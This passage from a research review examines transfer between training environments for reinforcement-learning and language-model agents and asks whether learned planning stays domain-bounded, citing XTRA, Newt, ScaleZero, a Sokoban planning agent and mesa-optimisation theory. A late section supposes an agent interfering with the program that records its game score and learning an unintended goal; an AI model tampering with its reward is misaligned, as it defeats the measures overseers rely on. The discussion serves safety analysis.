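| Cognition | +2.2 | **+16.7** | +3.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +4.7 | 33.1 | 33.1 |
| Geometry | −1.1 | +4.6 | **+6.6** | −0.3 | +5.9 | −3.4 | 17.1 | 12.3 |
| Graphs | +0.1 | +8.7 | +2.8 | **+0.1** | +8.4 | +3.5 | 23.6 | 23.6 |
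| Logic | +2.3 | +11.0 | +1.9 | −0.1 | **+9.0** | +3.0 | 27.2 | 27.1 |
| Puzzles | +1.9 | +8.5 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +9.9 | **+6.9** | 28.6 | 28.3 |

Meng and colleagues summarise each row by its transfer breadth:

B(s) = Σ max(0, Δ)

Here Δ is the change in one target category, and the sum runs over all six. The formula replaces every loss with zero, so B cannot reveal negative transfer. For Geometry:

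B = 0 + 4.6 + 6.6 + 0 + 5.9 + 0 = 17.1

Net sum = −1.1 + 4.6 + 6.6 − 0.3 + 5.9 − 3.4 = 12.3

A source that improved one category by 20 points and lowered another by 50 would still have a breadth of 20.

B also includes improvement in the source category, which is not transfer between categories. Without it, Geometry is still last, with a breadth of 10.5, but Cognition falls from first place to fifth, with 16.4. This correction slightly disadvantages Cognition, because it removes the target category that improves most from training of any kind. Training on Cognition produces gains totaling 14.2 points on the four categories other than Cognition and Algorithmic, compared with 12.3 for training on Algorithmic.

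Meng and colleagues attribute Cognition's breadth to its variety of skills, such as mental rotation and completing visual patterns. Many Geometry tasks, by contrast, require one number that the model can estimate from the picture. The number of environments doesn't explain the gap well, since Cognition has 10 and Geometry has 8, while Graphs has 23 and a lower breadth than Cognition. Nobody tested the skill-variety explanation by varying the mix of skills within a category. The matrix also has no error margins, so the smallest changes may be noise.

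### Learning the wrong default

Meng and colleagues trained a model on one multi-turn game at a time. Eleven of the 12 transfers to another game were positive. The exception was the transfer from FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a frozen grid without falling into holes, to 2048, where it slides numbered tiles to merge equal ones. Training on FrozenLake raised the model's score on that game from 0.3 to 97.7 but lowered its 2048 score from 0.2 to −2.5. That is a large drop for 2048, since training on 2048 itself raised the score by only 6.0.

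They attribute the harm to the source teaching a default strategy that is wrong in the target. FrozenLake rewards cautious movement from one square to the next. In 2048, every move shifts the whole board and adds a random tile, so the agent has to consider how all the tiles will fit together. Similarly, they say Geometry harms performance on Algorithmic tasks because it teaches a habit of reading an answer off the picture when the task requires working through a procedure.

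The same explanation fits the BabyAI agent's supposed dependence on action lists, and Lumine's attempts to jump across gaps in a game that has no jump action. Unlike unfamiliarity, it can explain why training in one environment would make an agent worse in another. It remains a hypothesis, though, because we can't tell from a low score which strategy an agent used. Replaying the FrozenLake-trained agent's 2048 games would show whether it moved as it had in FrozenLake or made a simpler mistake, such as choosing invalid moves.

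Training on FrozenLake also helped on some targets in the same matrix, improving Minesweeper by 6.5 points and Sokoban by 8.6. *Connect the Dots* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B improved in an unseen alchemy environment and a simulated command line after practising on sequences of four tasks in FrozenLake-Obscure, a text version of FrozenLake. Whether a default strategy is harmful therefore depends on the target, and perhaps on the way the model is trained.

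### Where the studies disagree

WebShop and ALFWorld appear in two of the studies, which allows a rough comparison:

| Starting model | Trained in ALFWorld, change in WebShop | Trained in WebShop, change in ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, 3 billion weights | +6.6 | +9.9 |
| Xi and colleagues, 7 billion weights | +5.7 | −2.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, after WebShop practice | −19.2 | −15.0 |
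| Liu and colleagues, warmed-up | −7.8 | −4.9 |

The starting models probably account for much of the disagreement. Xi and colleagues began with released Qwen models, while Liu and colleagues first gave Llama some practice in environments they would later test, so part of what their agents lost was a recently acquired skill. A model that starts near zero, as in Gym-V's games, has little to lose. Recent practice can't explain every loss, because further training in WebShop also weakened Llama's ability in ALFWorld, where it hadn't practiced. The two studies also score WebShop differently, with Xi and colleagues giving partial credit.

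They also differ on which environments are good sources. ALFWorld was the worst source for the warmed-up model but helped both Qwen models on average. TextCraft was the best source for the larger Qwen model and the worst for the smaller one. Any rule that predicts transfer only from properties of the source environment, such as its richness or complexity, will get some of these cases wrong.

Studies also disagree about whether transfer is better between similar environments. Liu and colleagues conclude that realism and similar wording are not the main factors. ALFWorld and SciWorld are their most similar pair, but training in ALFWorld reduced the warmed-up model's SciWorld score from 18.0% to 10.0%, while training in the much less similar Sokoban reduced it only to 13.0%. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in six social environments. Its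 two largest gains were between two price-negotiation tasks, and training in one of them raised the score in the other from 0.174 to 0.491. Training on calendar scheduling caused large drops in one of those negotiation tasks and in job interviews.

These findings are compatible if transfer depends on similarity in what the agent has to do. Two negotiations require the same tactics, and SearchQA and WebShop require the same kind of searching. ALFWorld and SciWorld both describe rooms and objects, but a procedure that works in a household may be wrong in a laboratory.

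### Training in many environments at once

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, found that training in more environments helps only sometimes, even though it might be expected to counter bad defaults learned from narrow training. They gathered 200 visual environments and increased the number used for training while keeping total computation fixed. Performance fluctuated and sometimes fell as they added environments.

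To find out why, they made text and image versions of the same tasks and compared one jointly trained model with separate specialists. Joint training reduced the average score by 1.3% with text (from 70.4 to 69.5) and by 10.7% with images (from 48.4 to 43.2). The image version also had several pairs of environments with strongly conflicting gradients. Since the tasks were otherwise the same, this is good evidence that interference depends partly on whether the agent observes text or images.

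Zhu and colleagues then chose 30 environments that together covered a wide range of abilities, avoiding those that duplicated one another or had conflicting gradients. On held-out environments, a model with 4 billion weights got these scores:

| Training environments | Single-answer tasks | Tasks with many turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 200 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30 sampled evenly by category | 17.9 | 7.1 |
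| 30 selected | 21.0 | 12.2 |
| 34 selected without checking for conflict | 18.5 | 6.8 |

Using fewer environments didn't help on its own, so the improvement came from the selection, and most of the benefit depended on avoiding conflicts. But with computation fixed, a model trained in 200 environments gets less practice in each. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some environments may not have had enough training, so a larger budget might favour the full set.

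Smaller collections of environments have also produced positive transfer. *LatentGym* (2026) describes a model trained on three of four environments at a time and tested on the fourth. The trained model beat the untrained one in all four cases, by 14% on average. *CrossEnv* (2026) reports gains on new combinations of environments the models had already seen in training. Two of its three models also improved on workflows of up to 28 tool calls after training on workflows of no more than 14, but the smallest model's performance on longer tasks declined late in training.

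In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) tested more distant transfer, from games to reasoning problems that need only an answer. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games drawn with text characters, another on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 programming problems. On 3,100 held-out problems, the original model scored 56.0%, the programming model 59.0%, the mathematics model 62.3% and the game model 63.5%.

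The game model's 7.4-point gain is substantial, but its lead over the mathematics model is only 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 2.0. That interval accounts for the choice of problems but not variation between training runs, so another run might reverse the order. The test also included puzzles about games and graphs, which may favour a model trained on grids. Creus Castanyer and colleagues found no conclusive change on separate mathematics and software-engineering benchmarks.

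A model's ability to predict one environment can also transfer to others. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes language models trained as world models. The researchers used reinforcement learning only on data from a command-line terminal, and prediction scores for the terminal rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Scores also rose from 52.0 to 63.5 for software engineering, from 20.2 to 32.0 for web search, and from 53.5 to 58.5 for calls to external tools.

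They interpret this as general knowledge about how environments respond to actions and how errors spread. The gains in the other three domains appeared within the first ten training steps, which seems early for a model to have learned much about how environments work. It may instead have learned to use its existing knowledge better, or just learned how much detail a prediction should contain. The scores measure prediction, so they don't show whether an agent using this model would choose better actions.

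## Domain-bounded planning: what the transfer results can and cannot show

Planning depends on a search procedure that generates and compares possible actions, a world model that predicts their outcomes, goals that determine which outcomes the agent rates as better, and an interface that turns the environment into network inputs and network outputs into actions. A language model that predicts an environment more accurately will therefore plan better in it only if the other three components also work there. One component may work in a new environment while another fails, so an agent's planning can be general in one respect and bounded in another.

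### MuZero: a general search and a narrow model

Programmers wrote the search in MuZero, the planning agent that Anand and colleagues tested on Procgen, and the agent learned nearly everything else. MuZero has used the same tree search to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. *On the Feasibility of Cross-Task Transfer with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) divides the learned part into an encoder, which produces the internal state; a dynamics network, which predicts the next state and the reward; and a prediction head, which suggests actions and estimates the return.

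The search rates a sequence of actions roughly by adding the predicted rewards along the way to the expected return at the end. Suppose the submarine in Seaquest is short of air. Surfacing earns nothing now but leads to a state with an expected return of 500 points. Picking up one more swimmer earns 50, but the submarine then runs out of air and earns nothing more. The search picks surfacing, by 500 to 50. Now suppose the dynamics network comes from a similar game without an air supply. It wrongly predicts that the submarine will survive either way, so the search, still working correctly, picks the swimmer by 550 to 500, and the submarine is lost.

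| Part of planning | In MuZero | In a new game, without further training |
|---|---|---|
| Search procedure | Tree search written by programmers | Runs as before |
| World model | Encoder and dynamics network | Makes predictions based on the old game |
| Goals | Predicted rewards and returns | Rates outcomes by what earned points in the old game |
| Interface | Screen images in, a fixed set of actions out | Works if the format is the same |

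MuZero's planning is therefore domain-bounded, although its search procedure is not. Extending it to a new game requires a better model for the search to use, which Xu and colleagues tried to build using knowledge from other games.

### XTRA: one world model for several games

Their method, XTRA, builds on EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that learns an Atari game from 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play. For each game, the researchers recorded about a million steps from 12 stages of EfficientZero's training, including a lot of poor play. They trained a separate teacher on each game's recordings, then trained one student network to match all the teachers' action probabilities and expected returns, as well as the rewards in the recordings.

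This two-step procedure, called distillation, resembles Actor-Mimic, except that the student is a world model with search rather than a plain policy. It was necessary because training one model directly on all the recordings with reinforcement learning gave low scores on all four games tested. The distilled student came close to the single-game models on three of the four.

The student then played a new game for 100,000 steps. During this fine-tuning, it continued to train on the old games too, with the loss:

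loss = loss on new game + Σ η(i) × loss on old game i

The weight η(i) depends on how well the gradient for old game i agrees with the gradient for the new game. The researchers periodically compared the two gradients over a run of updates and set η(i) to the fraction of updates in which their cosine similarity exceeded 0.1. If the gradients for Phoenix passed that threshold in 70 of 100 updates, Phoenix would get a weight of 0.7 until the next check. An old game whose gradients kept conflicting with the new game's would soon have no influence.

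In the main experiment, the targets were five shooting games and five maze games. For each target, the researchers pretrained on the other four games in its group. The scores below are averages over five seeds, given as multiples of ordinary EfficientZero's score on the same game. All versions except ordinary EfficientZero use a larger encoder.

| Version | Shooting games | Maze games | All ten |
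|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| EfficientZero with the larger encoder | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Pretraining, then the new game alone | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| No pretraining, but old games during fine-tuning | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Pretraining and old games, all weights fixed at 1 | 2.06 | 0.70 | 1.38 |
| XTRA | 1.36 | 1.11 | 1.23 |

XTRA's mean gain was 23%. Fixing the weights at 1 gave a higher mean, but only because of enormous scores on Demon Attack and Phoenix. The fixed-weight version did badly on the maze games, and its median gain was 4%, compared with 25% for XTRA.

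Xu and colleagues describe naive fine-tuning, which trains the pretrained network on the new game alone, as unsuccessful or even harmful. On Demon Attack it scored 6,382, against 11,523 for ordinary EfficientZero. But part of that deficit comes from the larger encoder, which scored only 4,691 when trained from scratch. Although naive fine-tuning made poor use of pretraining, it did better than a network of the same size trained from scratch on every one of the ten games except Ms. Pac-Man.

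The encoder's size also explains why XTRA lost to ordinary EfficientZero on some games in this group. XTRA scored 90 on Amidar and 985 on Wizard of Wor, while ordinary EfficientZero scored 110 and 1,033, but XTRA beat the larger EfficientZero on all ten games. XTRA's lead over ordinary EfficientZero on Demon Attack is less secure than its average suggests, because three of its five runs scored below EfficientZero's mean.

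In a second experiment, XTRA pretrained one network on eight games before training it on five others. Its mean human-normalised score was 187%, against 129% for EfficientZero, but the medians were almost equal, at 35% and 33%. Krull and Assault account for nearly all of the difference in means. On Seaquest, XTRA scored 750 against EfficientZero's 1,100. XTRA's larger network scored 771 when trained from scratch, so pretraining did not cause the shortfall or reduce it.

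### What carried over between games

To find out which parts of the network were useful, Xu and colleagues reset some of them before fine-tuning on shooting games. Keeping only the pretrained encoder was slightly better than starting from scratch. Keeping the encoder and the dynamics network produced most of XTRA's gain. Also keeping the prediction head made no significant difference. More of the network carried over than in the scaled Q-learning study, where only the encoder did. The researchers suggest that a dynamics network is harder to learn from two hours of play than an encoder is.

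The dynamics network predicts rewards as well as states, so the results do not establish that the agent transferred knowledge of how games work, which is what a planner needs. In a shooting game, knowing that hitting an enemy earns points may be as useful as knowing how a bullet moves. Resetting only the reward predictions would separate transfer of the world model from transfer of goals.

The benefit also depended on the type of game. After pretraining on maze games, the agent learned shooting games about as well as EfficientZero did from scratch. The eight-game experiment may not show broader transfer, although Xu and colleagues describe its games as having no discernible properties in common. Its pretraining set included Carnival, Centipede and Phoenix, which they classed as shooting games in the main experiment. They put Assault, one of the two targets that improved most, in the same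 class.

Before fine-tuning, the pretrained agents had the same search procedure but no experience of the new game. The researchers describe the agents' zero-shot ability as notable because they did better than a behaviour-cloning agent trained on the same recordings. But the agents scored below random play in six of the nine games with a listed random score, including Centipede (1,207 against 2,091) and Wizard of Wor (9 against 564). Phoenix was an exception, at 8,073 against 761. Search evidently helped little in most of these games until the model had learned something about them.

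### World models for hundreds of tasks

*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) extended this approach to 200 tasks in ten domains, including robot arm control, walking and Atari games. Its agent, Newt, receives a written instruction and usually measurements, such as joint positions, rather than an image. Newt starts with 10 to 40 demonstrations of each task, then practises all the tasks together. A learned policy suggests a sequence of actions, which Newt improves using its world model before acting.

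Newt's model was trained on predictions three steps long, but in most of eight test tasks, Newt could carry out a plan of up to 48 steps without looking at the environment again and do almost as well as when it replanned at every step. It failed where small prediction errors built up, as in walking, or where the game contained random events, as in Assault.

The researchers then fine-tuned Newt separately on 20 held-out tasks, without demonstrations:

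| Practice on the new task | Newt | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 0.013 |
| 100,000 steps | 0.868 | 0.480 |

This is strong positive transfer, but the comparison doesn't establish that planning transferred. Newt brings a pretrained policy to the new task as well as a world model, and either could explain its early lead. The held-out tasks also came from several domains, and Newt wasn't compared with an agent pretrained on just one domain. On its Atari training games, Newt often did no better than behaviour cloning, which the researchers attribute to the games having little in common beyond their actions.

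Newt is also a clear example of an interface hiding a skill. In six held-out tasks that required a robot arm to push an unfamiliar object, Newt succeeded in 0.3% of attempts. When the researchers replaced the object's name in the instruction with "cube", an inaccurate word but one from the training tasks, the success rate rose to 21%. For picking up and placing objects, the same substitution reduced success from 10.5% to zero. Newt had trained on only one fixed instruction per task, so it had little opportunity to learn how changing one noun changes the meaning of a sentence.

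Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model for All Tasks*, trained a planner closer to MuZero, ScaleZero, on 26 Atari games at once. They compared it with specialists trained by an earlier method, UniZero, and with a single UniZero network trained on all the games:

| Agent | Mean human-normalised score | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 26 UniZero specialists | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| One UniZero network | 0.31 | 0.16 |
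| One ScaleZero network | 0.39 | 0.16 |

The ScaleZero paper interprets the model's higher mean as positive transfer. The evidence for that is weak, because ScaleZero's mean was only 0.01 above the specialists', its median was lower, and the specialists lacked its improved design. The result does show that a shared world model can suffer interference and that changing the design can reduce it. In an earlier test on eight games, the plain network learned Seaquest and then lost most of what it had learned, while its play at Pong remained stable.

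The models in all these agents are tested by running the agent in an environment, so a poor result could come from prediction errors or from problems in the search, the goals or the controls. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes an extension of Newt's benchmark for models that predict images, with 200 tasks for pretraining and ten held out. Measuring prediction errors on the held-out tasks would test the world model separately from the agent.

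### Planning inside a single-game agent

An agent may also learn to plan without being given a search procedure or a separately trained world model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this in an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The agent's network, called a DRC, has an internal grid that matches the 8 by 8 board, and it passes information around this grid three times before each move.

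They would call this planning only if the agent formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. To look for plans, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations. For each square, a probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, or that it never would. Probes that read the activations did far better than probes that read the board, so the network had already computed much of this information.

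Together, the predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a short, blocked route with a longer one. The decoded plans became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps before its first move.

The plans that the probes decoded influenced the agent's choices. Bush and colleagues tested this by building levels with a short and a long solution, then altering the agent's activations to represent the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent took the longer walking route in 90% to 99% of levels, compared with 28% to 34% after random changes of similar size. It pushed a box along the longer route in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% after random changes.

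This agent's planning is more general than a memorised list of solutions, since the researchers show examples of it forming plans on boards with extra boxes or with walls that appear during play. But its plans consist of pushes from one square to the next, and the layout of its network matches the board. In MuZero, an engineer can replace the world model and keep the search. In this agent, the search and the knowledge of Sokoban are part of the same learned computation, and it's unclear what would remain of the search in a game without boxes or squares.

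Bush and colleagues report similar evidence from a DRC agent in a small version of Pac-Man. This suggests that the design can learn to plan in more than one game, but it doesn't show that planning learned in one game works in another. They say that whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment "remains unanswered".

### The argument that planning stays bounded

The transfer results suggest an argument that generalist agents have not learned to plan in general:

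1. A general planner would help in held-out environments by more than shared perception and controls can explain.
2. The gains that researchers have observed mostly follow shared perception and controls.
3. Therefore these agents have not learned a general planner.

The word "mostly" weakens the conclusion, because a general planner might account for the rest of the gains. But both premises have larger problems.

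A general planner helps only if the other parts of planning work too. XTRA's agents had a general search but still did worse than random play in most new games, because the rest of the network had not learned those games. Newt almost never managed to push some objects until the instruction contained a familiar word. On new Meta-World tasks, MuZero controlled a familiar arm but had to discover which outcome earned the reward. An agent can therefore have a general search procedure and still score low on held-out tasks. For a low score to be evidence against a general search procedure, the experiment would have to give the agent an adequate world model, a goal it can recognise and controls it can use.

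Planning must also be useful in the environment. If looking one step ahead is enough, as Anand and colleagues suspect it may be in Procgen, a general planner would have little advantage over a good reactive agent, however well its planning transferred.

Many of the agents in these studies also had no particular need to plan. Gato, SIMA and NitroGen learned by copying recorded actions. If the recordings include situations like the one it faces, an agent can copy the result of someone else's planning without planning itself. The Sokoban agent shows that an agent can plan internally without an explicit world model, so these agents may plan too. But if they don't, we can infer little from that about agents trained by trial and error on puzzles that are hard to solve without planning.

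The second premise has better support. Scaled Q-learning's gains came through its encoder, and both SIMA and NitroGen transferred common skills better than game-specific ones. XTRA is a partial exception because its dynamics network also transferred, although that network helped only when the games were alike. Counting similar movement and rewards as another kind of shared structure would make the argument hard to test, since almost any successful transfer could be explained that way afterwards.

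The language-model results are a more serious exception. Training on search questions helped one agent shop, although the two environments share no images or physical controls, and training on text games improved another model's answers to reasoning problems. The models seem to have transferred a way of working through a task. However, other language-model agents got worse at tasks outside their training environment, and Liu and colleagues' measure of planning complexity, one proposed predictor of transfer, mostly reflects how often the agent fails. The results show that useful procedures can transfer between environments, but not that planning is one of them. Like SIMA 2, these agents also started with broad knowledge from a language model, so their abilities didn't come entirely from the training environments.

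Agents trained only on games have shown little sign of planning successfully in unlike games without further training, but a small amount of training may be enough to change this. XTRA's agent initially scored 1,207 on Centipede, below random play, but reached 5,681 after the equivalent of two hours of practice, compared with 3,323 for EfficientZero. Zero-shot tests can show where an agent already plans well, but they don't measure how much new data it would need to plan well elsewhere.

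### The argument that reasoning will not stay confined

The opposite argument is based on how agents are trained rather than on their test scores. If an agent has to solve many different problems, learning a general method may be easier than learning a separate response to each. That method would also work on new problems, including ones the developers never intended the agent to handle.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the most explicit account of why this might happen. It calls a trained network a mesa-optimiser if the network searches internally through possible actions or plans for those that score well on some objective. Training can improve a network's behaviour by tuning its responses directly or by building a search that finds good actions when the network runs. Direct tuning has to be spread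 over all the situations the network will meet, while a search can concentrate on the current one.

They express this in a toy model. An environment has N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has a total budget P, and building a search of strength x costs f(x). Both P and x are measured in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of policies under consideration. The optimisation applied to each situation is then:

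(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x². With two kinds of situation, the best choice is x = 1, which gives 50.5 bits per situation, barely more than the 50 from direct tuning alone. With 20 kinds, the best choice is x = 10, which uses the whole budget and gives 10 bits per situation, compared with 5 from direct tuning alone. A learned search is therefore more worthwhile when there are more kinds of situation.

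The result depends on the assumption that building a search takes about the same effort however varied the environment is. Hubinger and colleagues defend this by arguing that optimisation is a general algorithm, though they acknowledge that the effort won't be completely independent of the environment. The assumption is reasonable for 20 mazes with the same rules, but less so for 20 Atari games, because the search also needs a world model for each game. If the effort were N × x² instead, the best value of x would be 0.5 for any number of games, and variety would no longer favour a stronger search. Whether diverse training produces a general planner may therefore depend on how much the environments share, just as transfer does.

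The training method must also be able to find a search procedure. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it may never find one that is useless until most of it is in place. Hubinger and colleagues expect larger networks and networks with memory to make learned search more likely, and a penalty on computing time to make it less likely. They also suggest keeping each system's training tasks highly restricted, for example by building many narrow services instead of one general system.

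Proponents of restricting an agent's training tasks acknowledge that this might not be enough to keep its planning within one domain. If training strongly favours simple programs, a network trained on one long maze might learn a general maze solver, because the solver takes less information to describe than every turn of the route. The Procgen results suggest that this preference is often too weak in practice to produce general skills. Agents that practised a fixed sequence of levels learned almost nothing general, and MuZero did worse than blind play on new mazes after training on 500 mazes.

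Even if diverse training produces general reasoning, it doesn't follow that the agent will have broad goals. An agent may be competent to bring about many outcomes, but its goals determine which ones it pursues. An agent that can plan in almost any environment might do so only to carry out its current instruction.

Hubinger and colleagues use a maze to show how an agent's abilities can transfer to a new setting even when the intended goal does not. The agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might go to the doors or to the red objects. Its ability to navigate transfers in both cases, so measuring only how efficiently it moves could not reveal which goal it learned. Success at reaching red objects also does not suggest that it has any goal outside the maze.

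Narrow goals don't guarantee narrow behaviour either. An agent whose only goal is a high Seaquest score might interfere with the program that records the score, if its world model covered that possibility and its interface allowed it. Hubinger and colleagues warn of extreme actions like this, which fall outside a system's intended behaviour. Whether an agent would take such an action depends on all four parts of planning, and a transfer score combines their effects into one number.

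### Routing, shared perception or a shared planner

The two arguments disagree about what a generalist network has learned, which researchers can test more directly by examining the network. The routing conjecture in *Gato's Generalisation* is that Gato would recognise each domain from features of its input, such as the type of data and the pattern of positions in the sequence, tag the task internally, and then send it along a separate pathway. The author calls the last step the most speculative and expects the real mechanism to be messier.

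Separate routing, shared perception and a shared planner would leave different traces:

| Hypothesis | Held-out scores | Ablations | Probes of internal activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate routing per task | Good only when a new task resembles one training task closely enough to use its pathway | Disabling one task's pathway harms that task and few others | Tasks use largely separate sets of features |
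| Shared perception only | Gains follow visual similarity, not the need to think ahead | Resetting everything after the encoder removes little of the benefit | Objects and positions have a common code across games, but plans do not |
| Shared planner | Gains are largest where thinking ahead matters, if the model, goal and interface are adequate | Disabling the search harms many tasks, especially those that need foresight | A probe for plans in one game also works in another, and altering those plans changes behaviour in both |

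The essay proposes testing how many layers of Gato a simple classifier needs before it can identify the task. That would help locate any tags, but it could not establish separate routing, because a shared planner also has to know which game it is playing, and Seaquest is easy to distinguish from Boxing by the screen alone. The ablation is more informative, because if the features most active in Seaquest were switched off and performance fell as much in Boxing as in Seaquest, the two games could hardly be using separate pathways.

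ScaleZero shows that some separation can be useful. Its network contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a learned router sends each input to a few of them. Of all the design changes that Pu and colleagues tried, this one produced the largest and most consistent improvement. They estimate that once the router has settled, the conflict between two tasks is at most about:

G × U / (a × b)

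G is the greatest conflict within any one expert, a and b are the numbers of experts the two tasks use, and U is the number they share. If each task uses four experts and the two tasks share one, the limit is G/16. This supports the idea that routing reduces interference, but Gato has no built-in router of this kind, and ScaleZero's tasks still share a search procedure, so routing and a shared planner can coexist in one agent.

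XTRA fits none of the three hypotheses neatly. Its gains depended on the dynamics network, so shared perception was not enough, but programmers supplied the search, so the agent can't have learned that from the games. A shared world model is a fourth possibility. For an agent with a separate search, the contribution of planning in a held-out game e is easy to measure:

D(e) = S(agent with search, e) − S(same agent without search, e)

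Suppose that after a little fine-tuning on a new game, an agent scores 40 with search and 25 when it takes the action its prediction head rates highest. Both scores come from the same network, with the same perception and controls, so the 15-point difference, D(e), is what search adds in that game. If D(e) is large in games similar to the training games and close to zero in unlike ones, the agent's useful planning is bounded, whatever its total scores are.

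An agent like the Sokoban player has no separate search to switch off, so researchers would have to study it with probes and interventions like those Bush and colleagues used. They could train one DRC agent on Sokoban and on a second grid puzzle with different rules, then look for plans in both. If a probe trained on Sokoban could also decode the agent's plans in the other puzzle, and altering those plans changed its moves there, that would be good evidence for a shared planner. Failure on the second puzzle would be harder to interpret, because the agent might use the same search procedure in both puzzles but represent its moves differently.
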